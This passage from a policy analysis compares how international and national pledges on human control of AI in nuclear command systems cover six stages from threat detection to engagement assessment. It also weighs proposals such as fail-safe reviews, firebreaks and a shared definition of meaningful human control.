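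*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the reasons governments gave. Russia thought the discussion was premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet held it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan said the resolution did not address risks outside command systems, or differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

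The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the only specific benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it quotes their 2022 promise approvingly. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-weapon states also wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create.

### The texts and the six stages

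In the table, "yes" means the wording plainly covers at least some of the work at a stage, and "unclear" means officials could reasonably read it either way.

| Text | Detection | Decision | Command receipt | Targeting | Launch | Assessment | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, 2022 | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Not stated |
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Not stated |
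| American posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | In the loop |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not stated |
| American law, fiscal 2025 | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | In the loop when carrying out orders |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In or on the loop |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated |
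| American NPT report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | In the loop |

Targeting is unclear in most rows because planners do most of it years before a crisis. An officer who updates the list of options during an attack is informing the president's decision, but it is less obvious that an engineer who assigned a bunker its vulnerability number in peacetime was doing so.

The pledges give engagement assessment the least attention. The American texts of 2022 and 2026 cover it because they include decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which a president can hardly make without knowing what the strikes have done. The joint paper refers only to decisions on employing nuclear weapons, which may or may not include decisions to stop.

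The row for the UN resolution uses the broad American definition of nuclear command systems, which includes warning sensors and planning. According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. A government using the narrower definition could comply with the resolution without applying it to its satellites and radars.

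### Informing, executing and deciding

A pledge that covers "informing" a decision includes threat detection, decision support and engagement assessment, and one that covers "executing" it includes command receipt and launch. A pledge about only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as in the Biden–Xi statement, includes none of these stages. Under that statement, a state could use one program to determine that an attack was under way and another to generate the only response shown on the president's screen, then send the order straight to the missiles once the president approved it.

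The narrow wording might permit the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, since one could argue that the president had made the decision months earlier. The 2022 American wording would rule it out, because software would confirm the attack and carry out the response without anyone acting at the time.

The people who stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worked in threat detection, so the Biden–Xi statement would not have protected their role. AI also seems to be arriving first in this kind of work. In remarks that the Arms Control Association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". It is unclear from the quotation whether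 those streams include missile warnings.

Even the broad wording leaves a large gap, because no government has published a list of the actions it considers critical. Su and colleagues found that states generally have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. A defence ministry can therefore automate a step and later decide that it was not critical.

### A system that approves in two minutes

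Suppose a country builds a system in which one program combines satellite and radar data and automatically sends any warning of an attack to the president, unless an officer watching it blocks the warning within 30 seconds. A second program ranks three responses, and nobody has to approve the list. The president reads the list and approves the top option within two minutes. Crews then authenticate the order and launch the missiles as they do now.

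The table shows which texts this would violate if the country had accepted all of them. In the last column, a direct link from the command centre to the missiles replaces the crews.

| Text | With launch crews | With a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Kept | Kept |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Kept | Probably kept |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Probably kept | Unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Probably kept | Unclear |
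| American law, fiscal 2025 | Kept | Broken |
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Unclear | Broken |
| American posture review, 2022 | Broken | Broken |

The first version clearly breaks only the posture review's pledge. Confirming an attack is surely critical to informing a president, and in this version the warning goes out unless the officer stops it, so the officer is on the loop instead of in it. General O'Shaughnessy asked for this kind of change in missile detection in 2020, but the Pentagon could not extend it to the final assessment of an attack without breaking the promise it later made in the review. It is less clear whether this version breaks the joint paper's pledge, because an officer who watches and can intervene might provide both "control and involvement".

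The country could easily fix the breach by requiring the officer to press a button before the warning went out. The officer would then be in the loop, but 30 seconds would still be too short to check much. None of the pledges requires the person to have independent evidence or a realistic chance of disagreeing, so an approval given with almost no checking would still satisfy them.

The two minutes may be too short to meet a different promise. In the same list as their pledge on human control, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that they continued to set up procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The U.S. Department of Defense makes a similar claim in the posture review. Neither document specifies how long is sufficient, but two minutes is less than a third of the seven that Blair's timeline allows, which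 Blair thought far too few.

Some countries would find it very hard to promise a minimum time. During fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A leader with that little time can control the response only by waiting for the missile to land.

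### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject of AI at the White House in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the Chinese summary of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This wording is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all AI, but it doesn't mention any specific weapon or decision. The American summary announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

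These arrangements include no verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the Americans used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document.

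An incident channel could provide a new source of evidence at the detection stage, which the pledges do not. If an American program malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese command network, Washington could say so before Beijing treated the intrusion as the start of an attack. But this works only if Beijing answers, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that a Chinese response may take days because it needs approval from the top leadership. A channel that slow might help after a suspicious network failure, but not during a missile attack.

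### Proposals to make the pledges operational

*Fail-safe reviews* are independent, periodic examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. She argues that all three assumptions may no longer hold, and that pledges about the final decision do not cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations or targeting.

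In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, the US Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. A similar review designed for AI could take the six stages in turn and establish who has to act at each one, what that person can see apart from the machine's output, how much time there is, and what happens when the person disagrees with that output.

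Reviewers could also test whether human control works, for instance by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many the staff catch. They would need many tests to show that failures are rare. If officers missed 10 percent of false warnings, they would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4 percent of the time. If they missed 1 percent, it would take about 300 tests to make a perfect score similarly unlikely. Even then, officers who suspect an exercise may be more sceptical of warnings than they would be in a war.

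In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about *firebreaks*, automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. One such barrier might let a program read warning data but leave it unable to send anything to the crews. This is a sensible rule for most decision support. A barrier on the command link itself would be riskier, because a fault could block a valid order.

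Kimball also wants a formal commitment to human control, preferably a binding one, and a move away from postures that require prompt retaliation. The change of posture would probably do more for human control than the commitment, because it would give everyone from the warning staff to the president more time to notice a mistake.

Arms Control Today ran two features on the same problem in its November 2026 issue. One, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. The other is about reducing the risks of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

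The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue between American and Chinese experts since 2019, and its main idea on human control is a shared definition of the term. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes the proposals, which two participants published shortly before the Trump–Xi meeting. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He also proposes explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems.

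Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival country's nuclear command systems. Existing pledges don't cover such attacks because they concern a state's own weapons. Under them, a state could keep people in every stage of its own firing sequence and still let a program disable its rival's early-warning systems.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. A workable definition of "meaningful" human control would need to specify which stages it covers, and whether a person at each stage must act or only be able to stop the machine.

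### Can anyone check?

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot verify human control. Inspectors could count the people in a launch centre, but they could not see whether the missiles would also accept an order from somewhere else. A warning centre looks much the same whether its staff confirm each alarm or only watch a program do so. As with Poseidon, even inspecting the software would give only temporary assurance, since it could be changed afterwards.

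Fail-safe reviews avoid part of this problem because a country's own cleared experts carry them out. But foreign governments would have to trust the results, and would probably see little of them. A state could publish its method and the number of faults it had fixed without revealing the faults themselves. This would give a rival weak evidence, but more than the pledges provide now.

A related objection is that only honest governments would follow a definition of human control. A government that cheated would gain time, and perhaps some certainty of retaliation, over one that complied. This objection is reasonable for launch and command receipt, where a state that secretly removed its crews could expect its orders to be carried out more reliably. It is weaker for threat detection, because a state that removes people from its own warning system also risks starting a war over a false alarm.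 A government therefore has a selfish reason to keep good human checks there even if its rivals do not, although a state that launches under attack may value the extra minutes more.

The third objection is that vague wording may have made agreement possible. Biden and Xi could endorse one short clause because it required neither of them to change anything or reveal what their systems did. When the General Assembly asked for published policies on the whole command system, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained. The vote is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it, because the governments also gave other reasons.

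Some governments have agreed on specific wording. France, Britain and the United States jointly accepted the wording on informing and executing, and Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, later endorsed it. Agreement has been harder to reach with China and Russia. China has avoided that wording in its statements on nuclear weapons, and Russia rejects undefined terms but has offered no definition of its own.

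A government could make progress on its own. The United States, for example, could publish a list of the actions it considers critical at each stage and say whether a person has to take them or only supervise. It would not have to describe the software or the timing, and Congress could check the list in secret hearings. However, officials might keep the list short to keep their options open, and that might make it easier to automate everything left off it.
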